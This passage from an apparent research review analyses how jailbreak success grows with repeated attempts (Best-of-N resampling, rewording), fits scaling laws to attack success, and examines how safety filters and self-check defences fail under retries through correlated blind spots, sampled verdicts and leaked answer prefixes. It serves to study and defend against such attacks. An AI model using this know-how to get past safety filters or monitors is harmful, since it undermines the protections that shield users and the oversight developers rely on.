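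He and colleagues ran Best-of-N with 100 attempts per request. The success rate was 54.5 percent on GPT-4o, close to the original result, and 71 percent on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They tested newer hosted models with only 20 attempts, different requests and a stricter judge. The success rate on that test was 12 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 36 percent for gpt-oss-120b.

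These hosted models seem harder to attack this way, but 20 attempts are too few to show much about a persistent attacker's chances. In the original experiment, only 22 to 30 percent of the successes on the Gemini models came within the first 100 of 10,000 attempts. He and colleagues also ran every target at temperature 0, which removes most of the random variation an attacker gets from resampling.

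Repeating a request without changing it also appears to help an attacker less on some hosted models, at least over a modest number of attempts. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating plain requests up to a fixed limit raised the success rate from 3.2 to 5 percent on Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.6 to 7 percent on GPT-4o, compared with a rise from about 7 to 22 percent on Meta's open Llama 3.

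In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested newer Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. Applying six fixed alterations to every request succeeded in 0.17 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent on Claude Fable 5. An attacking model that rewrote requests in response to refusals succeeded for 8.5 percent of the requests on Opus 4.8 and 5.0 percent on Fable 5. The later Fable 5.1 was no safer on this test, at 8.8 percent.

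Franco's results suggest that standard disguises have become much less effective against these models, but that rewording a request in response to refusals still works on some requests. The results don't show how well thousands of random alterations per request would work.

### Improving the prompt or drawing again

Best-of-N uses its whole computing budget on attempts, while many other attacks use nearly all of theirs to improve one prompt, which they then test once with greedy decoding. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, ICLR 2026) treats making more attempts and improving the prompt as competing uses of a single computing budget.

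They ran five existing attacks on four open models, saved the prompt after each improvement step, and drew many completions from every saved prompt. Using the more than five billion tokens this generated, they calculated how well the attacks would have done with different splits of computing between improving prompts and drawing completions. With the same total computing, using more of it to draw completions raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points. This approach also matched the success rate of the ordinary attacks with up to a hundred times less computing.

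Extra draws can help an attacker more than an improvement step because each draw takes so little computing. One step used as much computing as 35 to 392 draws, depending on the attack. If a prompt has p = 0.01 and a step uses as much computing as 92 draws, an attacker could make 93 draws instead of taking the step and drawing once. Those 93 draws have a 61 percent chance of at least one success. The step would have to raise p from 1 percent to 61 percent to give a single draw the same chance.

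Few of the improvement steps came close to that. Only one of the five attacks consistently produced better prompts as it went on, though a second did so to a lesser extent. Even the most effective attack mainly made refusals rarer. For most models, the answers that were not refusals became hardly any more harmful.

The researchers also tried plain redrawing, with no attack at all. These are the success rates at temperature 1:

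| Model | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 16% | 35% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B with extra safety training | 1% | 3% | 3% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B with extra safety training | 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

Redrawing an ordinary request worked poorly on the last model. One of the five attacks had a 12 percent success rate against that model with a single draw and 54 percent with only 50 draws. When p is close to zero, an attacker may need to improve the prompt before repeated draws are worthwhile.

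The judge's mistakes inflate these figures. The manual check mentioned earlier confirmed only 59 percent of the flagged greedy answers, and 54 percent of the answers that were the only one flagged in their run. Correcting for these mistakes lowers one attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 32 to 25 percent with one draw, and from 65 to 62 percent with 50 draws. Drawing more answers still helps the attacker, although the correction for 50 draws is probably too small if the judge's mistakes aren't independent.

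The hundredfold saving is in computing, and all four models tested were open, with fewer than 10 billion parameters each. An attacker with a copy of the model can draw answers from it privately. On a hosted service, every draw is a request that the company can count, bill and investigate. The attacks that needed the least computing often used 100 to 200 draws where the ordinary attack used one, so they could do worse than the ordinary attack on the measure that He and colleagues prefer.

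### How much of it is usable?

An answer can count as a success in these studies without being useful. Hughes and colleagues counted any information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete, reasoning that small pieces can still help someone do harm. They say most of their successful answers were comprehensive.

Other checks suggest that judges can overstate how often attacks succeed. Biroli had people review 500 answers from one small model without seeing the judges' labels. They found that only 14 percent of the answers flagged by one judge were harmful, compared with 79 percent of those flagged by a stricter judge. Franco rechecked apparent successes with a panel of five models and required at least four to agree. The panel confirmed about 47 percent.

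Altering a request can also damage the answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested one kind of alteration that appeared to succeed 96 percent of the time when they checked answers for refusal phrases, but only 2.7 percent of the time when a model graded the content. On one of the models they tested, 31 of 50 answers merely restated the request.

Zhang and colleagues attacked models that had an added defence and graded how useful the successful answers were. On Llama-3.1-8B, 67 of 100 requests succeeded, but only 24 of those produced specific details that someone could act on. The same was true of 8 of the 22 successes on Qwen2.5-7B and 1 of the 15 on Gemma-2-9B. But these models are small and may not have been able to produce much useful detail.

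More capable models may give an attacker better answers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) compares accuracy on five benchmarks with and without 28 jailbreaks. On average, the jailbreaks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by between 3 and 15 percentage points. With extended thinking on, its accuracy fell by about 5 points or less on four benchmarks, but by 24 on the fifth. If this also holds for dangerous subjects, a rare success on a strong model could be more useful to an attacker than many successes on a weak one.

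Benchmark requests are also much simpler than most serious harmful projects. They are usually single questions, and the judges reward specific, convincing answers, so wrong instructions can score well. A real project may need many correct answers. If it needs ten, each with p = 0.001 per attempt, an attacker who can recognise each success needs about 10,000 attempts on average, because they can keep each correct answer while working on the next.

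## How fast does the risk grow with the number of attempts?

For a single request, the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)^N, implies that the chance of failing every time falls exponentially with the number of attempts. But researchers usually report the success rate at N averaged over a list of requests with very different values of p, and this average grows much more slowly.

Suppose that half the requests on a list have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.0001:

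| Attempts | Success rate, p = 0.1 half | Success rate, p = 0.0001 half | Whole list | Wrong answer from the average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 82% | over 99.9% |

The last column puts the average harm probability, about 0.05, into the formula for a single request. The result is correct for one attempt but much too high for 100. Nearly all of the average comes from the easy half, and once those requests have produced a harmful answer, more attempts at them don't raise the success rate. The whole-list column is also misleading. Its success rate barely changes between 100 and 1,000 attempts, so a tester who stopped there might wrongly conclude that the other half of the requests were safe.

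### From unequal requests to a power law

On a real list, p varies from request to request. After N attempts, a request with p far above 1/N has almost certainly produced a harmful answer, and one with p far below 1/N almost certainly hasn't. So the share of requests that have not yet produced a harmful answer is roughly the share with p below 1/N.

Suppose the share of requests with p below some small value x is proportional to x^b. The remaining share after N attempts is then proportional to (1/N)^b, or N^(−b). This is a power law, so multiplying N by ten always multiplies the remaining share by the same factor. With b = 0.3, that factor is 10^(−0.3), or about one half.

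A value of b below 1 means requests are concentrated near p = 0. With b = 0.3, half as many requests have p below 0.0001 as below 0.001. If the small values of p were spread evenly, b would be 1 and only a tenth as many would. However many attempts an attacker has made, plenty of requests still need ten times more.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that this pile-up produces a power law when N is large and that, under mild conditions, nothing else does. They also checked the argument on data from the Best-of-N experiments, in which a program randomly altered each request until one attempt succeeded. The chance of failure fell exponentially for each individual request, and the power law appeared only in the average across requests.

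Hughes and colleagues, who ran those experiments, had found the law by fitting curves. The form they used was

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each model and type of input. Plotted on logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with slope −b. When the success rate is close to 100 percent, its negative logarithm nearly equals the remaining share, so the formula agrees with the one derived above. At low success rates the two differ, and the argument about p near zero doesn't justify the fitted formula there.

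Using power-law fits to only the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues forecast the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. But their forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates. The curve for GPT-4o also bent slightly below the straight line, which means the attack was improving faster than a power law.

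Llama 3 8B departed from the power law more clearly. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request to this model succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no cluster of requests with near-zero success rates to slow the average down. They also suggest that power laws may be common partly because benchmark designers choose tasks of widely varying difficulty and researchers are more interested in results that show a neat pattern. If so, the exponent b depends on the list of requests as well as the model, and a developer can't apply it to a different list.

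### An exact power law from 100 attempts

A developer can't reliably predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts by estimating p for each request from 100 attempts and putting the estimates into the formula, because this method fails for the hardest requests. If a request produced no harmful answer in 100 attempts, its estimated p is zero, and the formula gives it no chance of producing one in any number of attempts.

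Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by fitting one distribution to all the requests together. They assume that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Near zero, its density is proportional to p^(α − 1), which is just the kind of pile-up that gives a power law. For large N, the remaining share is

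[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. The α here plays the part of b above. To forecast from n attempts to N, Feng and colleagues multiply the measured remaining share at n by (n/N)^α.

The test used 159 harmful requests, three kinds of attack, two models and two judges. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. Estimating each p separately gave an average error of 12.04 points.

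However, nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, and a small error in percentage points can be large relative to the share of requests on which the attack still fails. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the forecast success rate was 96.4 percent and the measured rate was 98.7 percent. The forecast failure rate was therefore 3.6 percent, nearly three times the measured 1.3 percent. The low forecasts here and in the work of Hughes and colleagues suggest that the failure rate may fall faster than a power law at high N.

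The formula can also be solved for the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate. Cutting the remaining share to a tenth takes 10^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is 100 times as many if α = 0.5 and 10,000 times as many if α = 0.25. Feng and colleagues' formula therefore implies that a small α means slow growth, although they remark the opposite. In the three cases they report for a success rate of 95 percent, the predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These predictions don't extend far beyond the data, since the fits already used 200 attempts per request.

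Curve fitting can also overestimate the risk. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note that an early trend may reflect a part of the curve that soon becomes negligible. For example, suppose the share of requests remaining after N attempts is 0.9/N^0.6 + 0.1/N^0.1. The first term dominates at the start, and a straight line through the first ten attempts predicts that 0.9 percent of requests remain after 10,000. The true figure is 4.3 percent, because the second term shrinks so slowly. Kazdan and colleagues add that the points on such a curve all come from the same samples and have unequal errors, so ordinary regression weights them incorrectly. Like Feng and colleagues, they recommend fitting a Beta distribution to the counts of successes.

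The Beta distribution doesn't fit every case. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to a defended model by adding a group of requests with p = 0. The fitted curve gave a success rate of 55 percent at 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 67 percent. Some requests succeeded on nearly every draw and others only rarely, and one Beta curve couldn't describe both groups. The researchers drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts.

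### A crossover to exponential growth

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that an attack can change the form of the law. When they repeated harmful requests unchanged, the remaining share followed a power law. When they added text that automated attack programs had produced, it fell faster, as

C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

where C, ν and μ are constants. The last factor is exponential, and it eventually outweighs the power law.

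The exponential factor appears when p has a minimum above zero across all requests. If every request has p of at least 0.001, each attempt removes at least a thousandth of the remaining share. The constant μ is −log(1 − minimum p), which is very close to the minimum. So with a minimum of 0.001, the exponential factor has little effect at 100 attempts but a very large one at 10,000.

Halder and colleagues explain the minimum with a model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which the added text shifts probability towards groups of unsafe answers. Some requests stay almost perfectly safe when the shift is weak, but none do when it is strong. In their experiments, the curve bent away from a power law for Llama-3.2-3B but stayed close to one for a stronger model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5. If the result is general, the crossover is mainly a problem for weaker models under strong attacks.

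But an exponential can also appear just because the list of requests is finite. Such a list has a lowest p, and once the other requests have all succeeded, the curve depends only on the hardest ones. In the example at the start of this section, which has only two values of p, the share remaining after the easy half has succeeded is 0.5 × 0.9999^N, an exponential.

### Biroli's case for a drifting exponent

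Biroli argues that this explains the reported crossover, and that the power law isn't exact either. The argument depends on a model of how each harm probability arises, borrowed from the physics of particles escaping over a barrier.

In this model, a harmful answer has to get past two barriers. One belongs to the request and stays the same however an attacker alters the wording. The other is random and depends on the particular altered version. For a version with baseline barrier A and extra barrier B, the harm probability at temperature T is

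p = e^(−A − B/T)

with a maximum of 1. Raising the temperature therefore helps against the extra barrier but not against the baseline. For Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted average of A is 2.1, so even the most favourable version of a typical request would produce a harmful answer in only about 12 percent of draws.

Five numbers describe the whole list of requests. Two are the average and spread of the baseline barrier. Another two give the average and spread of the requests' susceptibility to alteration, which determines how high the extra barriers tend to be. The fifth is the correlation between baseline and susceptibility. Averaging the earlier formula for N altered versions with M draws each over all the requests gives a success rate of

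average over requests of { 1 − [average over versions of (1 − p)^M]^N }

With one draw per version, only each request's average p matters. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of this average roughly follows a bell curve across requests. The tail of a bell curve thins out faster and faster, so extremely hard requests are rarer than under any power law. The exponent therefore rises slowly as N grows, roughly with the logarithm of N.

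The best evidence for the drift comes from Qwen2.5-7B, because no single request made up more than half of the remaining share before 5,000 attempts, so one hard request can't explain the result. Under the stricter of two judges, the measured exponent rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.24 at 100, 0.53 at 1,000 and 0.65 at 3,000. Biroli's model gave 0.13, 0.23, 0.48 and 0.63 at the same points. A power law of the kind Hughes and colleagues used, fitted to the first 100 attempts, never gave an exponent above 0.28. Ten times as many attempts would cut the remaining share by about 42 percent at an exponent of 0.24 and by about 78 percent at 0.65.

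For Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, Biroli also fitted the model to 100 altered versions of each of 400 requests and compared its predictions with a separate run of 10,000 versions. With the more lenient judge, the predicted remaining share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.6 and 1.9 for the Beta method of Feng and colleagues. With the stricter judge, Biroli's model was typically off by a factor of less than 1.1, and the Beta method by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8.

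This is a good test of the shape of the curve, but a poor guide to how few samples a developer would need to forecast it. The fit used 300 draws from each of the 100 versions, or 30,000 answers per request, which is more than the 10,000 in the run it predicted. By contrast, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to forecast 1,000.

The evidence about the crossover is more mixed. Biroli took random subsets of the 400 requests and found that the exponential part of the curve began later in larger subsets, as expected if the hardest request on the list causes it. With a true minimum p, the starting point would be roughly the same for any subset size. But Biroli's model covers random alterations and explicitly excludes attacks that improve the added text step by step, which Halder and colleagues used. Such an attack might still create a true minimum. The finite-list effect applies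 to any attack, so Halder and colleagues' curves could reflect both effects.

Judges' mistakes can also create a false minimum. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of answers to a request, that request's measured p can't fall below about 0.01. On the 20 hardest requests to Qwen2.5-3B, a manual check found only 2 harmful answers among 97 that only the lenient judge had flagged. The exponential part of that curve therefore mostly reflects false alarms. Halder and colleagues also used a language model as judge, and the odd strings added by their attacks could make it err more often, though these errors may not explain the whole effect.

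All five models in Biroli's study are open and have between 3 and 9 billion parameters. Only the two Qwen models had the run of 10,000 attempts, and most of the results come from one list of English requests. When Biroli tried a second list with 200 requests, the new model again beat the Beta method under the lenient judge. Under the stricter labels, at least 86 of the requests never succeeded in 1,950 attempts, and all the methods did about equally well.

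### New versions or more draws

Biroli's two barriers explain why redrawing loses value after the first few draws from one version. More draws are wasted on a version with a high extra barrier, while a new version may have a low one. When every answer uses the same share of the budget, new versions are therefore never a worse use of it. Redrawing can be worthwhile for someone who runs the model, because they can process a prompt once and generate several answers from it. For Qwen2.5-3B, if processing the prompt uses as much of the budget as generating one answer, about four draws per version is most efficient.

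A developer's limit on attempts should therefore count every answer, including regenerated ones. Regenerating answers keeps most of its value over more attempts on Gemma-2-9B than on the other models. If a service used a similar model, allowing ten answers to each of 100 prompts could give an attacker nearly as many useful attempts as allowing one answer to each of 1,000 prompts.

### What the laws imply for a limit on attempts

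Suppose a developer measures a success rate of 17 percent at 10 attempts and 50 percent at 100. All three laws can fit both figures, and the table shows what each then predicts. The drifting law assumes a spread between requests close to the one Biroli found for Llama-3.1-8B, and the law with a crossover assumes a minimum p of 0.001.

| Attempts | Power law | Drifting exponent | Crossover to exponential |
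|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 84% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The dispute hardly matters for a limit of 100 attempts or fewer, because the developer can measure the success rate directly. If the limit is so strict that the expected number of successes, N × p, is small for every request, then the risk is roughly proportional to the limit whatever the mix of requests, so halving the limit roughly halves the risk.

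The laws give different predictions when a developer allows thousands of attempts or an attacker gets round the limit. Under the power law, about one request in eight has still not produced a harmful answer after 10,000 attempts. Under the drifting law it is one in fifty, so a developer who wrongly relied on the power law would overestimate the remaining protection about sixfold. If the chance of a harmful answer per attempt has a true minimum p, the limit has to stay well below 1/p (1,000 attempts in this example), because protection soon disappears beyond that point.

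None of the three laws allows for requests that can never succeed. If some requests had p = 0, the curve would level off below 100 percent, and no limit would be needed for those requests. But even after 10,000 failures in a row, p could still be above zero, so a curve that has leveled off could always start rising again later, as in the example with two kinds of request.

### Telling the laws apart

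A test with many attempts on a moderate number of requests could distinguish a power law from the alternatives. With 159 requests, the figures in the table imply that about 19 would remain after 10,000 attempts under the power law and about 3 under the drifting law, a gap too large to attribute to chance. After 1,000 attempts, about 40 and 25 would remain, a difference that is suggestive at best.

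The drifting law and the crossover are harder to tell apart, since they leave about 25 and 19 requests respectively after 1,000 attempts. After 10,000, a drifting law leaves so few requests that the hardest one may already determine the curve's shape. A longer list of requests would help distinguish them, as would applying Biroli's test with subsets to the optimised attacks that Halder and colleagues used. If the exponential part still began at about the same number of attempts with a list ten times as long, a real minimum p would be the more likely explanation.

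Most of those attempts should go to the hardest requests. Once a request has succeeded many times, more draws add almost nothing to the estimate of the curve at high N, where the curve is nearly the same whether p is 0.25 or 0.75. Kazdan and colleagues propose a sampling rule that always tries the hardest request next and breaks ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts so far. The rule did much better than equal sampling on artificial data with a few very hard cases, but they found it difficult to isolate its benefit on real data.

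Someone would also have to read the flagged answers to those hard requests, because a small rate of false alarms looks the same as a minimum p. This is manageable because the hardest requests produce few flagged answers. The test would be most informative on current hosted models, since the published runs of 10,000 attempts on hosted models date from 2024. In those runs, the slight bend for GPT-4o fits a drifting exponent but is too small to rule out the other explanations.

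## How do filters behave when a request is tried many times?

An attempt gets past an output filter when the model writes a harmful text and the filter misses it. To find the chance of this, take each harmful completion the model could write, multiply its probability by the chance that the filter lets it through, and add up the results. The total is the leak per attempt:

leak = p × m

Here p is the prompt's harm probability, and m is the filter's miss rate on that prompt's harmful completions, weighted by how often the model writes each one.

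Suppose 2 percent of sampled answers are harmful and the filter misses 1 percent of those. The chance that an attempt gets a harmful answer past the filter is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 0.02 percent. Over 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9998^10,000, or about 86 percent. An attacker would need 35 attempts for an even chance of success without the filter, and 3,466 with it.

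This calculation assumes that the filter checks a new text on every attempt. Suppose instead that an input filter always gives the same result for the same request, and that it misses 1 percent of dangerous requests, each with p = 0.02. The average leak is again 0.02 percent per attempt, but an attacker who sends every request 10,000 times without changing it succeeds with only about 1 percent of them, because the filter blocks the other 99 percent every time. If the attacker rewords the request before each attempt and the filter's mistakes are independent from one wording to the next, the success rate goes back up to 86 percent.

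### Shared blind spots

For a list of requests, the leak is the average of p × m. Multiplying the average p by the average m underestimates it if the filter does worst on the requests the model is most willing to answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found this pattern in seven input filters. Karne wrote three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, varying how openly they stated the same aim, and sampled eight responses to each version from Google's Gemma-4-31B. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once.

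Each filter's threshold was set to flag 1 percent of ordinary harmless prompts. For the least open version of the model, four text classifiers caught refused requests between 1.1 and 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Filters that read the model's internal activations also showed this gap.

The model answered 71 of the requests in the middle version, which stated the aim plainly. Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 missed 65 percent of those answered requests, or about 46. It missed 23 percent of all the requests in that version, and applying that rate to the 71 answered requests would have predicted only about 16 misses.

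Karne attributes the overlap to the model and the filters both treating openly harmful wording as a sign of harm. Training one of the filters on all three versions, along with matching harmless requests, raised the share of answered requests it caught from 24 to 89 percent. Eight draws per request are too few to reveal the rarest answers.

Adding a second filter lets fewer harmful texts through only if it catches some that the first one misses. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might try to take. Two language models acting as filters each missed 10.5 percent of the actions. Both missed the same action 5.2 percent of the time, compared with the 1.1 percent expected if their mistakes were independent.

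Pairing a language model with a set of 174 text-matching rules worked better. The rules alone missed 13.4 percent of the actions, but only 1.3 percent got past both the rules and one of the language models, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their mistakes were independent.

With p = 0.02, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 20 percent chance of success if the joint miss rate is 1.1 percent, and about a 65 percent chance if it is 5.2 percent. A developer who multiplied the two filters' miss rates would badly underestimate the risk.

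A filter's own accuracy is also a poor guide to what it adds to other filters. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three language models had missed. By Yang's estimates, 32 to 62 percent of the overlap between the language models may come from actions that are hard for any filter to classify.

This study did not include an attacker who adapted to the filters. The rules missed 52.9 percent of the actions in a collection they had not been written for, and an attacker who knows the rules could evade them more often by writing actions that match none of them. The rules and the language models were nearly independent on the collections tested, but this may not hold under attack.

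Running the same filter on the prompt as well as the answer can catch very little extra. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that at least one of their filters could detect nearly every attack they tried, though they didn't test retries. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 5 percent of the prompts and 24 percent of the answers. It flagged neither in 76 percent of cases, so the prompt check caught almost nothing that the answer check would have missed.

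If either of two filters can block a text, the pair can't miss more harmful texts than the better filter would alone. In the worst case, the second filter catches nothing new and adds only computation and false alarms. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines pairs of models that check claims for errors, and reports that models from different families make less correlated mistakes but still miss some of the same errors. Reading the models' internal activations instead of their written verdicts lowered the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. The share fell because the internal readings were more accurate, though their mistakes overlapped at least as much as before.

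### Why a typical miss rate can be wrong for rare answers

Developers usually measure a filter's miss rate on a collection of harmful texts, but the m in the leak formula depends on the harmful texts that a particular model writes in reply to a particular prompt. Suppose 99 percent of the collection is ordinary harmful answers, of which the filter misses 0.5 percent, and 1 percent is unusual ones, of which it misses half. The overall miss rate is then about 1 percent.

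Now suppose safety training has removed a model's ordinary harmful answers, leaving only rare, unusual ones. The filter's miss rate is then 50 percent. With p = 0.02, a harmful answer gets through on 1 percent of attempts, and an attacker has an even chance of success after 69 attempts instead of 3,466.

Small differences in style can change a filter's miss rate a lot. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) describes a test in which a language model rewrote answers as stories while keeping their meaning. The miss rates of three safety classifiers rose by 24, 20 and 12 percentage points, although the new style barely affected human judgements. The test shows that a filter can miss harmful content that a person would easily recognise, but not that a model's rare harmful answers resemble stories.

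A filter's accuracy also depends on the model that writes the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that the accuracy of automatic judges depended heavily on which model was under attack, and that many did little better than random guessing. As noted earlier, garbled answers may account for part of this. Even so, a developer who puts an existing filter on a new model should measure the filter's miss rate again.

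HaloGuard 2.0, the output filter described earlier, missed 19.5 percent of harmful answers across six benchmarks. It missed 7.0 percent on HarmBench and 30.1 percent on WildGuardTest, which includes adversarial conversations. For a prompt with p = 0.02, an attacker would need 495 attempts for an even chance of success at the HarmBench rate, but only 115 at the WildGuardTest rate.

### An output filter that judged the prompt

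Lenin and colleagues tested the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 on 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one became harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The filter classified both answers correctly in only 13.9 percent of the pairs. It flagged both in 45.8 percent and neither in 40.4 percent.

In pairs of safe and harmful answers to the same prompt, the filter never flagged only the safe answer. If it had been classifying the answers themselves, but inaccurately, it should sometimes have done so. Lenin and colleagues conclude that its flags were based on the prompt. When it did flag a harmful answer, the first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harmful part began.

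If a filter gives the same verdict on every answer to a prompt, its miss rate for that prompt is either 0 or 100 percent. An attacker could never get past it by retrying a prompt it blocks, although it would also block refusals and safety advice. It gives no protection on the prompts it lets through. An average miss rate of 40 percent would not show that the filter misses everything on some prompts and nothing on others.

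An early attempt to correct the filter with matched safe and harmful answers raised the share of correctly handled pairs to 88 percent but barely improved the benchmark scores. Different models had written the safe and harmful answers, and Lenin and colleagues think the filter had partly learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. They then had the same model write both answers in each pair.

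The released filter averages the weights of the original and corrected filters. Averaging improved the benchmark results but made the filter worse at detecting harm partway through an answer. In an earlier round of training, an equal average had a detection rate of 47.6 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the corrected filter alone. The same process produced the test pairs and the corrective training data, so both rates may be lower on other texts.

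Even a correct alarm comes after the harmful part of the answer has begun. Lenin and colleagues advise services that can't tolerate this to hold back a short stretch of text before showing it. Otherwise, an attacker might piece together useful information from the beginnings of several blocked answers.

### Fixed and sampled verdicts

A retry gives the attacker a new answer and, with some filter designs, a new verdict on the same request. An input classifier computes a score and compares it with a threshold, so its verdict on a given text should always be the same. A separate language model at temperature zero works similarly but writes its verdict in words. In a self-check, the answering model produces the verdict on the request as part of its answer, so a service that samples its answers also samples the verdict.

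In practice, neither kind of verdict is completely fixed or completely random. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that leading models acting as judges changed their verdict in 2 to 9 percent of trials when researchers repeated a question at temperature zero or added a random string to it. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, resampled the reasoning that a safety filter writes before each verdict. This changed 2.5 percent of its verdicts on text and 7.8 percent on images.

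A 2.5 percent change rate could mean that most verdicts never change and a few borderline ones change often, or that every verdict has a small chance of changing. If a filter let a particular dangerous request through 2.5 percent of the time, someone who sent it 100 times would have a 92 percent chance of getting it through at least once. Na proposes a filter that skips the reasoning and calculates the probability of harm in a single pass. It scored slightly better than the reasoning filter on harmful answers and ran about 150 times faster, though it did worse on harmful requests.

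Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of fixed and sampled verdicts under retries. They drew 100 answers to each of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, for every combination of model, attack and defence. They tested four open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the larger Llama-3.3-70B. In the main attack, they put each request into a fixed disguise and sent the same text 100 times, so any differences between retries came from sampling.

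One of the defences was SAGE, a published self-check that tells the answering model to examine the request for harm and then either refuse or help. On Gemma-2-9B at temperature 1, 99.8 percent of single answers under SAGE were not harmful, compared with 95.6 percent when Llama Guard 3 filtered the input. But over repeated tries, SAGE allowed at least one harmful answer on 12 of the 100 requests, and Llama Guard 3 did so on 10.

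The 99.8 percent corresponds to 23 harmful answers in 10,000 draws, spread over 12 requests. Llama Guard 3 let through 444 harmful answers, all from only 10 requests. It blocked most of the other requests every time, but the attacker could keep drawing harmful answers from the few it missed. If the 444 had been spread evenly over all the requests, nearly every request would have succeeded within 100 attempts.

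A difference of two requests is too small to show that Llama Guard 3 is the better defence. But the results do show that a defence can let through about one nineteenth as many harmful answers per draw as another and still fail on just as many requests. Both percentages include refusals by the answering model, so neither is a block rate. The classifier itself blocked 92.5 percent of the draws.

### What happens when the sampling stops

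Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the answering model at temperature 0 to find out how much the sampled verdict contributed. This setting removes most of the randomness from the answers and SAGE's verdicts. They compared SAGE with SelfDefend, which asks a separate model a similar question and always runs that model at temperature 0.

Some requests should stop succeeding at temperature 0 even without a defence, because the attacker no longer gets a range of answers. The undefended models failed on 95 to 98 requests at temperature 1 and on 74 to 86 at temperature 0, a relative fall of 12 to 24 percent. The researchers subtracted this fall from the relative fall under each defence to get the "extra fall" below, given in percentage points with its 95 percent interval.

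| Model | Defence | Requests lost at temperature 1 | Requests lost at temperature 0 | Extra fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SAGE | 59 | 16 | 59 (44 to 73) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SelfDefend | 21 | 13 | 25 (5 to 44) |
| Gemma-2-9B | SAGE | 12 | 0 | 76 (68 to 85) |
| Gemma-2-9B | SelfDefend | 21 | 17 | −5 (−18 to 18) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SAGE | 17 | 1 | 82 (64 to 93) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SelfDefend | 20 | 16 | 8 (−7 to 24) |
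| Llama-3.3-70B | SAGE | 25 | 14 | 29 (3 to 52) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | SelfDefend | 18 | 15 | 2 (−24 to 26) |

For example, SAGE's losses on Llama-3.1-8B fell by 73 percent, from 59 requests to 16. The undefended model's losses fell by 14 percent, so SAGE's fell by 59 percentage points more.

Sampling affected SAGE much more than it affected SelfDefend on the three smaller models. On Llama-3.3-70B the estimated difference was 27 points, with an interval from −7 to 60, so it is unclear whether the two defences differ there. SelfDefend's verdict comes from a separate model, so the answering model's temperature could not change it. The experiment therefore mainly measures how much a sampled verdict increases an attacker's chances.

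Using the same model for the filter and the answer does not seem to explain the whole effect. A third defence, LLM Self Defense, uses the answering model to check the finished answer in a separate call. Its extra fall was 38 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 23 on Gemma-2-9B and 8 on Qwen2.5-7B, well below SAGE's on each model. Of the three defences, only SAGE combines the check and the answer in a single output.

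Within 100 attempts at temperature 1, SAGE failed to protect fewer requests than SelfDefend on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, even though SelfDefend's verdict is fixed and SAGE's can change between attempts. A service that allows few attempts could reasonably prefer SAGE on those models. But SAGE's failures are more likely to keep growing as an attacker repeats the same requests, because each attempt also gives the attacker another chance at a favourable verdict.

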